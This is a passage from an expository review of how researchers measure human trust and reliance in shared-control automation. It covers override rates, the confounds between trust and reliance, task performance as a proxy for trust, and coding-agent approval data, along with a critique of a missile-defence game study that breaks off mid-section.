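| Agent wrong | Correct override: 2 (1) | Missed error: 1 (2) |
| Agent right | Incorrect override: 1 (0) | Correct reliance: 2 (3) |

Two rates summarise the table:

correct override rate = correct overrides / all agent errors

incorrect override rate = incorrect overrides / all correct agent actions.

Emma's rates are 67 and 33 percent, and Fiona's are 33 and 0 percent. Both women have a gap of 33 percentage points between their two rates, so by this simple measure they are equally good at telling the agent's errors from its correct turns. They differ in how readily they intervene. Overrides per opportunity, which is 0.5 for Emma and 0.17 for Fiona, combines the ability to spot errors with the readiness to intervene. An operator who corrected all three errors and left every correct turn alone would also score 0.5. With only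 three junctions in each row, a single different decision would change a rate by 33 points, so a real study needs many more.

Mason and colleagues describe cases that belong in the less desirable cells. All but one of the participants who received the dead-end route on their second run followed it faithfully. One participant made the opposite mistake, retaking a long path remembered from an earlier run although the robot would have recommended a shorter one. Another gave the robot low trust ratings because they thought it was heading the wrong way, when it was recommending the most efficient route. These last two mistakes would look like justified distrust in a log that recorded only refusals.

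To fill in the table, someone has to decide whether the agent was right, and in continuous steering several paths may be acceptable. Raters working from recordings shouldn't see whether the person intervened, because a firm push on the stick makes an agent error look more likely. When the person overrides early, the researcher can't see what the agent would have done. In a simulator, she can restart the agent from the moment before the override and let it continue alone several times. If it hits the wall in most of these runs, the override was correct even though the original log contains no error.

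## Why people override or rely for reasons other than trust

When Emma pushes the stick at a junction, a researcher can work out from the log whether she was right, but not why she did it. She may distrust the agent, or she may trust it in general but have just seen it head for a wall. She may also think she steers better than it does, or be bored. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, warn that two people can both decide to rely on a system even though only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. A researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which of them that is.

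### Correcting visible errors

Apart from distrust, the simplest explanation for an override is that the agent made an obvious mistake. An operator who corrects every wrong turn she sees will override the agent more often when it makes more of them, even if her trust in it hasn't changed.

How people use automation depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews evidence that people respond more slowly to an alarm that often goes off for no reason, and check the situation themselves more often when an alarm tends to miss things. Two driving agents with the same error rate could likewise be overridden at different rates, because a driver can override an agent each time it brakes for a shadow but may not notice that it has failed to brake until it is too late. *Automation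 Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment that used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how the error biases of an imperfect decision aid affect trust and dependence, which it treats as separate outcomes.

### Self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. People tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to work by hand otherwise. Suppose Emma rates her trust in the delivery robot's agent at 8 out of 10 and her confidence in her own steering at 9, while Fiona gives ratings of 5 and 3. Trust minus self-confidence is −1 for Emma and +2 for Fiona. We would therefore expect Fiona to leave more of the steering to the agent, although she trusts it less.

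Patton tested this idea in a larger experiment with about 150 students. The students matched package barcodes while watching a truck fill up, and had to dispatch the truck within three seconds of it becoming full. An automated alert signaled when to dispatch and was wrong on 2 of 15 trucks. The students tried the task with and without the alert, then chose whether to have it on for the next block. They made this choice once in an easy version of the task and once in a hard one.

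Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once and those who chose it twice had similar levels of trust. Self-confidence differed between all three groups and was lowest among those who used the alert both times. The gap between self-confidence and trust also differed between all three and was largest among those who never used the alert. However, the students chose whether to use the alert before each block and gave these ratings afterward. Some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done, and those who had used the alert had also seen more of it.

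Self-confidence can differ from skill. Patton cites a route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues, in which people who planned badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid than people who planned well. In the truck experiment, students dispatched 63 percent of trucks correctly in the easy version and 57 percent in the hard one, but their self-confidence hardly changed. Comparing each person's control time with the time they need alone therefore corrects for skill but not for self-confidence, so researchers have to ask about self-confidence separately.

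Researchers should also analyze ratings of trust and self-confidence separately instead of subtracting one from the other. The difference score assumes that a point of trust counts as much as a point of self-confidence. It can also predict use of the automation when use depends on only one of the ratings, such as self-confidence. A regression with both ratings as predictors shows how much each contributes. Even together, the ratings leave a lot of the variation in use unexplained. Patton mentions a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people who trusted themselves more than the automation still didn't do everything by hand.

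### Workload and the effort of taking over

An operator with no attention to spare may leave the steering to an agent she doesn't trust. Most earlier research on aids that are always present found that people depended on them more as tasks got harder. The evidence is less clear for aids that people can switch on and off. In the truck experiment, 60 percent of students chose the alert at one level of difficulty and 55 percent at the other, which was not a significant difference.

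Patton followed this with two experiments in which participants had to detect hostile ships. When the task had four levels of difficulty, participants' use of the aid differed between the easiest and the hardest, so the difficulty of the truck task may not have varied enough. The last experiment changed how difficult the task seemed but not its actual difficulty. Perceived workload affected use of the aid, and so did changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence. Researchers who record only the number of obstacles or the traffic density could therefore miss part of the effect of workload, so they should also ask participants how demanding each run felt.

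A higher workload can also make people watch automation less, which could be mistaken for greater trust. Patton describes a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked at an automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell.

Taking over also requires effort, because the operator has to reach for a control, work out what the agent was doing and start steering from wherever it left off. Collier and colleagues suspected that similar effort was why participants left the robot arm's dial alone in most trials. In a 1995 experiment by Harris and colleagues, which Patton also describes, people with seven hours of training changed the level of automation more often than newcomers, partly because switching took them less thought. So if mode switches become more frequent during a long study, practice is as plausible a reason as declining trust.

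The order of practice can also affect reliance. Students in the truck experiment who first did the task by hand later chose the alert more often than those who began with it. Earlier research suggested they would choose it less often, because operators who start by hand tend to feel more confident in themselves. Either effect could be stronger in a given task, which is another reason to have half of the participants start with the agent and to check whether the order made a difference.

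### Risk, instructions and enjoyment

Perceived risk can change reliance while trust stays the same, as when a driver takes the wheel on a narrow bridge. Stites and colleagues list the risk of a wrong choice and confidence in one's own ability among the factors that can affect how far someone follows a machine's suggestion. To measure the effect of risk in shared control, a researcher could keep the agent and the route the same and change only what the hospital robot carries, such as blood samples instead of bed linen. Participants should also rate how risky each trip felt, since a spilled sample in a simulator may not worry them.

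Instructions can change a log just as much. A driver told to keep her hands on the wheel will apply steering torque constantly, and one told to intervene only in an emergency will rarely override the agent. Two laboratories could get different control times from the same agent because of one sentence in their briefings, which is a good reason to publish the exact wording.

Some people also steer because they enjoy it. Someone who likes driving may take the wheel on a winding road even if they have no complaint about the automation, and someone who operates a robot arm may want the satisfaction of picking up the cup herself. Researchers can estimate this by including stretches where the agent never makes a mistake and participants know it. Any steering during those stretches is unlikely to be error correction or distrust. Researchers can also ask participants whether they would want to steer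 even if the agent were perfect.

### How closely trust and reliance are related

Because reliance has so many other causes, trust alone should predict it poorly. In a dissertation, Patton collected 14 articles that measured both trust and dependence, the dissertation's term for using automation or following its advice. The average correlation across people was 0.15, so trust explained about 2 percent of the variance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The dissertation's discussion gives the average as 0.13, but the conclusion is the same.

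The average has some weaknesses. About half of the participants counted in the table of correlations come from a single paper, and several rows describe the same group of people. Only 6 of the 25 correlations concern people using automation, which is closer to shared control than agreeing with an alarm or a recommendation is. These six range from −0.23 to 0.71, and each comes from 23 or fewer people. The highest comes from an experiment with six participants, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97.

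Measurement error also makes correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a trust questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and an override count had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.22 would appear as 0.15. Even the true correlation would explain only 5 percent of the variance, so measurement error is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

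Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation between the two across people, and conclude that people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. This is strong evidence against ranking people's trust by how much they override an agent. It is much weaker evidence against using overrides to tell which of two agents people trust more, or when one person's trust changed, because those comparisons depend on different correlations.

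### Three correlations from one set of data

Suppose Gina, Hana and Iris each use three agents for six minutes. They rate their trust in each agent from 0 to 12, and the software records how many seconds they steer:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 3, 20 s | 6, 12 s | 9, 4 s | 6, 12 s |
| Hana | 4, 22 s | 7, 14 s | 10, 6 s | 7, 14 s |
| Iris | 5, 24 s | 8, 16 s | 11, 8 s | 8, 16 s |
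| Agent's average | 4, 22 s | 7, 14 s | 10, 6 s | 7, 14 s |

The researcher calculates the correlation across agents from the averages in the bottom row. As trust rises from 4 to 7 to 10, control time falls from 22 to 14 to 6 seconds, so the correlation is −1 and ranking the three agents by control time, longest to shortest, correctly orders them from least to most trusted.

The researcher calculates the correlation across people from the averages in the last column. Trust rises from 6 to 7 to 8 while control time rises from 12 to 14 to 16 seconds, so the correlation is +1. Iris trusts the agents most and also steers most, perhaps because she enjoys it. Anyone who took a long control time as a sign of distrust would rank the three women in the wrong order. If the researcher pooled all nine pairs of numbers, she would get a correlation of −0.84 and might never notice the problem.

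The correlation over time within one person requires several measurements of her with the same agent. Suppose Gina also rated her trust in agent B every minute:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Seconds of control | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

These values have the same averages as in the previous table, a trust of 6 and a total of 12 seconds. The agent made a mistake at the start of the third minute, and Gina's trust took two minutes to recover. But she steered more in every other minute because the corridor was crowded then. The correlation between her trust and her control time over time is 0, so her control time does not show that her trust fell.

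A study should report the correlation that matches its purpose. Someone comparing designs needs the correlation across agents, and someone predicting which drivers will intervene needs the correlation across people. An agent that adjusts its own share of control during a run needs the correlation over time within one person.

The correlation between trust ratings and control time across agents can overstate how well control time measures trust, because an agent's reliability affects both. People trust a more reliable agent more, but they also have fewer of its mistakes to correct, so control time would fall even if trust never affected their steering. Patton and Wickens looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. Estimates based on reliance would therefore tend to understate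 how much an improvement in the agent raised trust, even if they correctly showed that trust had risen.

### Approvals and interruptions with AI coding agents

Evidence on a much larger scale now comes from AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The developer can approve each action or let all actions run automatically, and can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a prompt.

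| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20 percent (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40 percent (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5 percent (around 10 sessions) | About 9 percent |

Experienced users seem to trust an agent more than new users do if trust is measured by approvals, but less if it is measured by interruptions. Anthropic attributes this difference to a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If so, both measures could change even if trust did not, because people have moved their checks from before the action to during it.

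When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may also come from people learning that they could change the setting. Selection may contribute too. People who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times, so the curve could rise even if no individual user became more willing to approve actions automatically.

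Users also interrupt agents for various reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 percent. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent of cases, users had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves. At least the last two reasons are compatible with complete trust. However, Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand because of privacy limits.

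Independent data suggest that interruptions are also a small part of users' disagreement with an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns but pushed back after 45.7 percent, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often whether the agent had written almost all of the final code or none of it, so the share of the work they gave the agent didn't indicate how often they objected to what it did.

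Users committed 65.0 percent of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9 percent when they wrote part of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better in the first case, or users may have checked it less carefully. These developers were early adopters, and language models did the classifying here as well, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users.

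The same person can also look trusting or distrustful depending on which behaviour a researcher records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kind of action without close review. Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, and less often to stop a risky action.

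Approval is a particularly weak sign of trust when it becomes a habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission requests. They could be judging well, if nearly all the requests are harmless, or they could have stopped reading them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare approval rates for harmless and harmful requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several plans, so on those plans having it turned on is no longer evidence that a user chose to give the agent more freedom. Studies that compare approval rates before and after the change would mostly measure the new default.

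### When reliance itself is what matters

Behaviour is still worth measuring. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) argue in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that in many fields what people do with a machine matters more than what they say about it. Their example is a radiographer who uses an aid to diagnose a tumour. The patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis, not on what the radiographer would write about the aid on a questionnaire.

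The argument is even stronger for shared control, where a failure to take over can cause a crash within seconds. If a regulator wants to know whether drivers will correct a lane-keeping system in roadworks, the share of errors they correct measures this directly, and a trust rating doesn't. Behaviour also has the advantage that drivers risk injury when they leave a car to steer through a bend, whereas they risk nothing by giving it a high trust rating. This advantage largely disappears in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

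The argument doesn't justify calling the result trust. Love and colleagues measured how far 89 people moved an estimate toward a machine's recommendation, and treated the size of the move as their trust in the machine. It is a good measure of how much the recommendation influenced them, but they could also have moved because they lacked confidence in their own estimates. Reporting the result as reliance avoids this problem without losing anything that matters for the radiographer's patient.

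A researcher who wants to change how much people rely on a system has to find out why they rely on it. Suppose drivers miss half of a system's errors in roadworks. The log of missed errors would be identical whether they trusted the system too much or were too busy reading diversion signs. Showing drivers where the system fails may help if they trust it too much, but it would probably do little if they are too busy, and they may need an earlier warning instead.

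Trust also affects people in ways that reliance doesn't reveal. Patton describes an operator who distrusts a system but has so much to do that she must depend on it anyway. She would have the same control time as a colleague who trusts the system, but she may be under more stress and may watch it so closely that her other work suffers.

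## Using task performance as a stand-in for trust

Task scores are the easiest data to collect in most shared-control experiments, because the software already records hits, collisions and time, and participants don't have to answer questions. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) includes team performance among the proxies for trust that a human-robot team could monitor during a mission.

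Researchers sometimes attribute a disappointing performance score to trust without having measured trust. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) reports no significant difference in navigation performance and suggests that differences in trust may be part of the reason. It bases this suggestion on earlier findings that low trust in a robot worsens joint performance and high trust improves it.

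### The premises

The argument for using task performance as a stand-in for trust is that people who trust a good agent let it help, so the team performs better. This argument depends on four premises, each of which can be false.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent does the task better than the person | With a poor agent, accepting help lowers the score |
| People who trust the agent more leave more of the task to it | A busy person relies on an agent she doesn't trust |
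| The more she leaves to the agent, the more the team benefits from its skill | The blended command is worse than either input |
| The runs are alike in every other way | One person is more skilled, or one route is harder |

Even when an agent never makes mistakes, a high score doesn't show that the operator trusted it. As Kohn and colleagues point out, she could ignore the agent and still score well by making the right decisions herself.

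### Three baselines and one team score

Suppose a person guiding a robot arm with a joystick hits 60 percent of targets alone, the agent hits 80 percent alone, and together they hit 70 percent. One explanation is undertrust. If either the person or the agent handles each target, and the agent's share of the targets is s, then

team score = s × 80 + (1 − s) × 60.

A score of 70 means that s is 0.5, so she kept half the targets for herself even though the agent was better at them. The formula assumes that the targets she kept were no easier or harder than the rest.

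Clumsy blending would produce the same score. She may trust the agent completely, but when a bottle is in the way, she steers left of it, the agent steers right, and the average of their commands knocks it over. If this spoils one in eight of the agent's hits, the team score falls from 80 to 70 percent. A log of both commands can help distinguish the two explanations. Undertrust would show up as targets she handled alone, and clumsy blending as misses while both were steering.

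If the agent hits only 40 percent of targets alone, the same formula reverses the meaning of a high score:

| Targets she leaves to the agent | Team score, agent at 80 percent | Team score, agent at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Half | 70 | 50 |
| All | 80 | 40 |

With the weaker agent, the person who distrusts it enough to do everything herself gets the best score. A researcher who used scores to measure trust would therefore rank people in reverse order of trust.

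Even when the agent is good, a person who relies on it less can score higher because they are more skilled. With an agent that hits 80 percent of targets, someone who hits 75 percent alone and leaves half of the targets to the agent scores 77.5 percent, while someone who hits 60 percent alone and leaves three quarters to it scores 75 percent.

Team scores also vary by chance. With 100 targets, the 95 percent confidence interval around a team score of 70 percent runs from about 61 to 79 percent, which covers nearly the whole distance between the two baselines. The baselines have errors too, so a short session can't show even how much she relied on the agent.

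### Tracking a curve with a robot arm

An experiment by Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, seems to support using task performance as a stand-in for trust. Twenty-four people used a handheld controller to make a robot arm in the next room follow a moving target for ten seconds, while watching a virtual image of the arm on a screen. Software blended their input with that of a highly accurate automated agent. Pan and colleagues set the agent's share at 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, but analysed only 0.2 and 0.8 so that people had time to adjust to a low or high level of autonomy.

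After each round of five trials, participants answered the eight performance items of the MDMT and rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a single question. Both measures were higher when the agent's share was 0.8, and the two correlated at 0.873. The average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 cm. Across all the data, people who tracked less accurately trusted the robot less, with a correlation of −0.563 between error and MDMT score.

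That correlation combines 48 pairs of scores, two from each participant, and the agent's share of control affected both trust and error. Based on the effect sizes, the share accounted for about 75 percent of the variance in tracking error and 24 percent of the variance in trust. Even if error and trust were unrelated at each level of autonomy, pooling the two levels would produce a correlation of roughly −√(0.75 × 0.24), or −0.42. The correlation within a level is therefore probably closer to −0.3, which an experiment with 24 people can't estimate precisely. After the same adjustment, the correlation between the two trust measures is still about 0.83, so their agreement doesn't depend on pooling.

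Trust probably didn't cause the better tracking either. Participants couldn't give the robot a larger share, although they could have followed its movements more closely. The blending formula reduced their errors. Because the robot aimed exactly at the target, a 5 cm error by the person became 4 cm in the combined command when the robot's share was 0.2, and 1 cm when it was 0.8. People who moved the controller equally well in both conditions would have cut their tracking error by three quarters, even if their trust in the robot hadn't changed.

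The error actually fell by 61 percent. People may have steered less carefully when the robot had more control, or the arm may have lagged slightly behind its commands. In either case, performance probably influenced trust rather than the reverse, with participants rating the robot higher because they saw the arm stay close to the target. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect comfort with good performance rather than greater trust.

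Changing the difficulty of the task while keeping the agent's share constant is a useful further test. This is part of what Pan, Eden and colleagues did in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024). Another 24 people moved the arm as fast as they could between targets arranged in a ring, with the agent's share at 0, 0.4 or 0.8. Fitts' law, a standard model of reaching movements, gives the difficulty of each movement as

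difficulty = log₂(distance / target width + 1).

Difficulty had a large effect on movement time (effect size 0.665) but a very small effect on trust (0.025). The agent's share of control affected both (0.549 and 0.138). At a share of 0.8, the equation Pan and colleagues fitted to their data gives an average movement time of 0.76 seconds for the easiest targets and 1.49 seconds for the hardest. A researcher who used speed as a proxy for trust would report a large drop that the trust ratings don't show. Trust did fall somewhat with difficulty at this share, perhaps because people held the robot more responsible for the result.

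### Trust and performance over repeated trials

Trust is more likely to affect performance when people can decide how much to use the agent. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 20 people sent a simulated rescue robot to a victim and back. They could steer it with a joypad or choose a destination on a map and let it navigate. Under human initiative, only the operator could switch between these modes. Under mixed initiative, the robot could also switch when its progress fell behind its planner's estimate.

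Ten people used each system for five trials. After each trial, they answered two questions about trust in the robot, two about confidence in themselves and two about shared understanding, meaning how well they and the robot had understood each other's intentions. The average scores, from 1 to 5, were:

| | Mixed initiative, first and fifth trials | Human initiative, first and fifth trials |
|---|---|---|
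| Trust in the robot | 4.60, 4.90 | 4.35, 4.55 |
| Self-confidence | 3.75, 4.50 | 4.15, 4.70 |
| Shared understanding | 4.15, 4.80 | 4.25, 4.70 |

All three increases were significant under mixed initiative, and none were under human initiative. But trust rose by 0.3 points in one group and 0.2 in the other, so the results don't show that mixed initiative builds trust faster. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a slower increase under human initiative.

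Under mixed initiative, people who reported better shared understanding finished sooner (a correlation of −0.72 with completion time) and switched modes less often (−0.66). Trust in the robot had no significant correlation with completion time, mode switches or time in autonomous mode in either group. These results make sense if good performance depends on predicting the robot, since an operator who knows when it will get stuck can take over at the right moment whether or not she trusts it.

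However, the evidence for this explanation is weak. With ten people in a group, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 to be significant, and most trust ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes a correlation harder to find. Some of the significant results could also be false positives, because comparing three questionnaire scores with six other measures in two groups gives 36 correlations, and about two would be significant by chance. The trust score was also partly a judgement of the outcome, because one of the trust questions was whether the robot's performance had contributed to the team's success.

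Trust and performance can even improve together because people take control away from the agent. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) had 12 people supervise a simulated armed vehicle that could aim and fire by itself. When the vehicle was bad at aiming and firing, missions still became faster over five trials, probably because operators learned to drive it closer to its targets. Their average trust in it rose from 58 to 78, although it was no more competent than before. Freedy and colleagues suggest that operators who know a vehicle will make mistakes come to trust that it will make them, so the ratings may have measured how predictable the vehicle was.

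A final score also may not show how close a task came to failing. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), changes in trust had no significant relationship with the rewards people earned in a task. But among successful tasks, a higher risk of failure was associated with a less favourable change in trust, most clearly at a medium workload. Similarly, a driver could lose trust in a car that nearly hits a barrier but stays in its lane, even if the near miss doesn't affect the score.

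Heron and Lau also found no significant relationship between overall trust and how accurately people solved puzzles with a talking robot. The correlations were between 0.05 and 0.20, but with 29 participants, even the highest is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.5. They did find a significant relationship between accuracy and the reliability part of one trust questionnaire, but they describe it as negative and print a positive coefficient, so its direction is unclear.

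### Secondary tasks and workload ratings

Using secondary-task scores as a proxy for trust assumes that someone who trusts the agent watches it less and so has more attention for the other task. But an agent that does more of the steering also frees the person's attention, whether or not they trust it, and they may use that attention to steer better.

In the curve-tracking experiment, participants also tapped a rhythm from memory. When the robot's share rose from 0.2 to 0.8, trust rose and people reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a six-question survey. Neither their tapping nor a measure of workload based on pupil size improved significantly. Several participants said that the robot's help made tracking "more manageable and interesting", so they may have put the attention they saved back into tracking.

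A later experiment had a similar result. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 14 people who guided a robot through a mock disaster site while comparing pairs of rotated shapes. Each person did this with and without on-screen scores for signs of human activity, radiation and sensor noise. With the scores, participants reported lower workload and gave higher ratings on a situational trust scale. Ruan and colleagues interpret these ratings as trust in the operator's understanding of the scene. Speed and accuracy at comparing shapes didn't change significantly. The trust result is tentative because they tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests.

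Secondary-task scores also depend on the instructions. Pan and colleagues told participants to prioritize steering, Chiou and colleagues told theirs to prioritize the secondary task, and Ruan and colleagues told theirs to treat all tasks equally. A low score could therefore mean that a participant was watching the agent anxiously or following instructions.

Workload ratings are no better as a proxy for trust. In the disaster-site experiment, trust in the system correlated with workload at −0.37 when the on-screen scores were available and at 0.05 when they weren't. With 14 people, neither value is distinguishable from zero. In the rescue-robot experiment, workload under human initiative correlated with self-confidence at −0.79 but did not correlate significantly with trust in the robot. A low workload rating may therefore mean that the operator feels capable, or just that the route was easy.

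### What performance does measure

Performance is much better evidence of whether reliance was appropriate, meaning that the person left the agent alone where it would do better and intervened where it wouldn't. In the example with three baselines, the team would have hit 80 percent of targets if the person had never touched the joystick. It hit 70 percent, so sharing control lowered its score by 10 percentage points, whatever she thought of the agent.

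The team could also have done better than 80 percent. If the person's misses and the agent's are independent, both miss on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 percent of targets. The team could therefore reach 92 percent if the person always knew which of them would succeed. No real operator can know this every time, but researchers can use 92 percent as an upper limit when judging how well a person chooses when to intervene.

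Freedy and colleagues proposed a score that compares interventions with the risk of leaving the robot alone:

relative expected loss = sum over trials of (probability of failure × cost of failure) / number of overrides.

Suppose a robot has a 50 percent chance of failing in each of four trials, and each failure loses 10 points. The expected loss is 20 points. Dividing this by the number of overrides gives a score of 10 for an operator who overrides the robot twice and 2 for one who overrides it ten times. A high score means few overrides for the risk involved. Freedy and colleagues also plotted overrides against expected loss to sort behaviour into overtrust, undertrust and proper trust, although these categories describe reliance rather than trust. They tried this with only one operator and no statistical tests, and the formula gives no score for someone who never overrides the robot.

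An operator may ignore a dangerous error and be lucky, so a good outcome doesn't always mean that reliance was appropriate. Researchers therefore need many trials, and the two-by-two table of overrides can show which decisions helped or hurt the score. They also need trials in which the agent fails, because when the agent is always right, an operator who has stopped watching scores as well as one who is ready to take over.

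## The three kinds of measure compared in one experiment

Ratings, control time and task scores are hard to compare when they come from different experiments with different agents. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021), Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues collected all three from the same people in the same rounds of a video game. They report that a model based mainly on game logs explained 91.5% of the variance in people's trust ratings (R² = 0.915), but their published tables suggest that the true figure is much lower.

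### One game, five agents

Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, defended cities against missiles falling on a screen. An agent moved the crosshair toward each missile, and the player could take over the aiming at any time with a game controller. Only the player could fire. The software logged each player's control time, which is the number of seconds she moved the crosshair herself.

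Everyone played first without an agent and then with five different agents, whose order varied between people. They played an easy, a medium and a hard round with each agent, and each round lasted 90 seconds. A missile appeared every four seconds in the easy round and every second in the hard one, where missiles also fell twice as fast. After each round with an agent, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11, which produced 450 ratings. They also completed the NASA Task Load Index once per agent to report their workload.

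The five agents differed in reliability and predictability. Playing alone, two hit about 70 percent of the missiles and two hit about 30 percent. In each pair, one agent tended to miss in the same direction, such as above and to the right, while the other missed in random directions. The fifth agent aimed perfectly. The paper's method section swaps some of the agents' names, but its results tables use them consistently.

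Daronnat and colleagues calculated three performance scores:

precision = missiles destroyed / shots fired

recall = missiles destroyed / incoming missiles

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a player faces 45 missiles, fires 60 shots and destroys 36 missiles. Her recall is 0.80, her precision is 0.60 because she wasted 24 shots, and her F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.69.

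These were the averages for each agent. The paper doesn't report relative control time, which here is each control time divided by the 25.1 seconds that people steered when they played alone.

| Agent | Trust (1 to 11) | Control time per round | Relative control time | Recall | F1 | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.1 s | 100 percent | 0.64 | 0.60 | |
| Epsilon (perfect) | 10.61 | 1.0 s | 4 percent | 0.98 | 0.91 | 4.8 |
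| Alpha (reliable, predictable) | 7.82 | 5.3 s | 21 percent | 0.82 | 0.68 | 9.6 |
| Gamma (reliable, unpredictable) | 6.28 | 10.6 s | 42 percent | 0.72 | 0.60 | 11.6 |
| Beta (unreliable, predictable) | 2.16 | 24.2 s | 96 percent | 0.60 | 0.54 | 14.6 |
| Delta (unreliable, unpredictable) | 2.17 | 27.7 s | 110 percent | 0.58 | 0.51 | 15.5 |

All the measures ranked Epsilon first, Alpha second and Gamma third, with the two poor agents last. A researcher who only wanted to rank these agents could have used any of the measures. But the agents ranged from perfect to worse than useless, so ranking them was an easy test.

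The comparison between Alpha and Gamma is harder because both hit about 70 percent of missiles on their own. Players trusted Alpha 1.5 points more, corrected it for half as long and reported a lower workload. Daronnat and colleagues conclude that people trust an agent more when they can predict its errors. However, players also destroyed more missiles with Alpha, so they may have trusted it because of the results. The agents may also have differed in skill, because finding no significant difference between their solo scores doesn't prove the scores were the same.

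### The limits of control time

With the two poor agents, people steered about as much as they did without any help, so their reliance on the agent could not fall any further. Because of this floor effect, control time would have been about the same with an even worse agent, however much less people trusted it.

Players needed to move the crosshair for only about 25 seconds to do the whole job. This limit is easy to overlook in the raw data because 25 seconds is only 28 percent of a 90-second round. Players may have spent the additional 2.6 seconds with Delta undoing its movements. The extra time probably doesn't reflect deeper distrust than with Beta, since the trust ratings for the two agents were almost identical.

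Those ratings were also close to the bottom of their scale, so they might have failed to show a difference too. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge that they made the poor agents too unreliable for people to notice differences in how the agents missed. A questionnaire in Daronnat's (2021) thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, which includes this experiment, supports that explanation. Players rated Beta as slightly more unpredictable than Delta (5.80 against 5.53), although Beta was designed to be the predictable one. The ratings for the reliable agents differed in the intended direction (3.33 for Alpha and 4.17 for Gamma).

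Everyone played alone first, so a lack of practice may have distorted the solo baseline. Control time also misses one form of distrust. Only the player can fire, so she can leave the crosshair to the agent but hold her fire until she is satisfied with its aim, and this still counts as reliance in the log.

### How closely each measure followed the ratings

Daronnat and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the values, between the 450 trust ratings and the other measures:

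| Measure | Correlation with rated trust |
|---|---|
| Control time | −0.80 |
| Workload | −0.73 |
| Recall | 0.61 |
| F1 | 0.55 |
| Precision | 0.50 |
| Age | 0.08 |
| Difficulty of the round | −0.08 |

Control time followed the trust ratings most closely, then workload, then the performance scores. The performance scores probably came last partly because they depend heavily on the difficulty of the round. In a pilot test, ten people who played alone averaged an F1 score of 0.88 in the easy round and 0.46 in the hard one. Trust hardly changed with difficulty, so a poor score in a hard round is weak evidence of low trust.

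The correlations also combine differences between agents, between people and between rounds. Across the five agents' averages, trust and control time correlate at −0.98. The averages and margins of error in the paper suggest that differences between agents alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.6 across all rounds, even if trust and control time had been unrelated among rounds with the same agent.

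The observed −0.80 is stronger than that, so people who steered more with a given agent probably trusted it somewhat less. But the paper doesn't report correlations for each agent separately. The 450 ratings also come from only 30 people, 15 each, so they provide less evidence than 450 independent ratings would.

### Checking the R² of 0.915

To predict trust from several measures at once, Daronnat and colleagues used linear regression. The model multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results:

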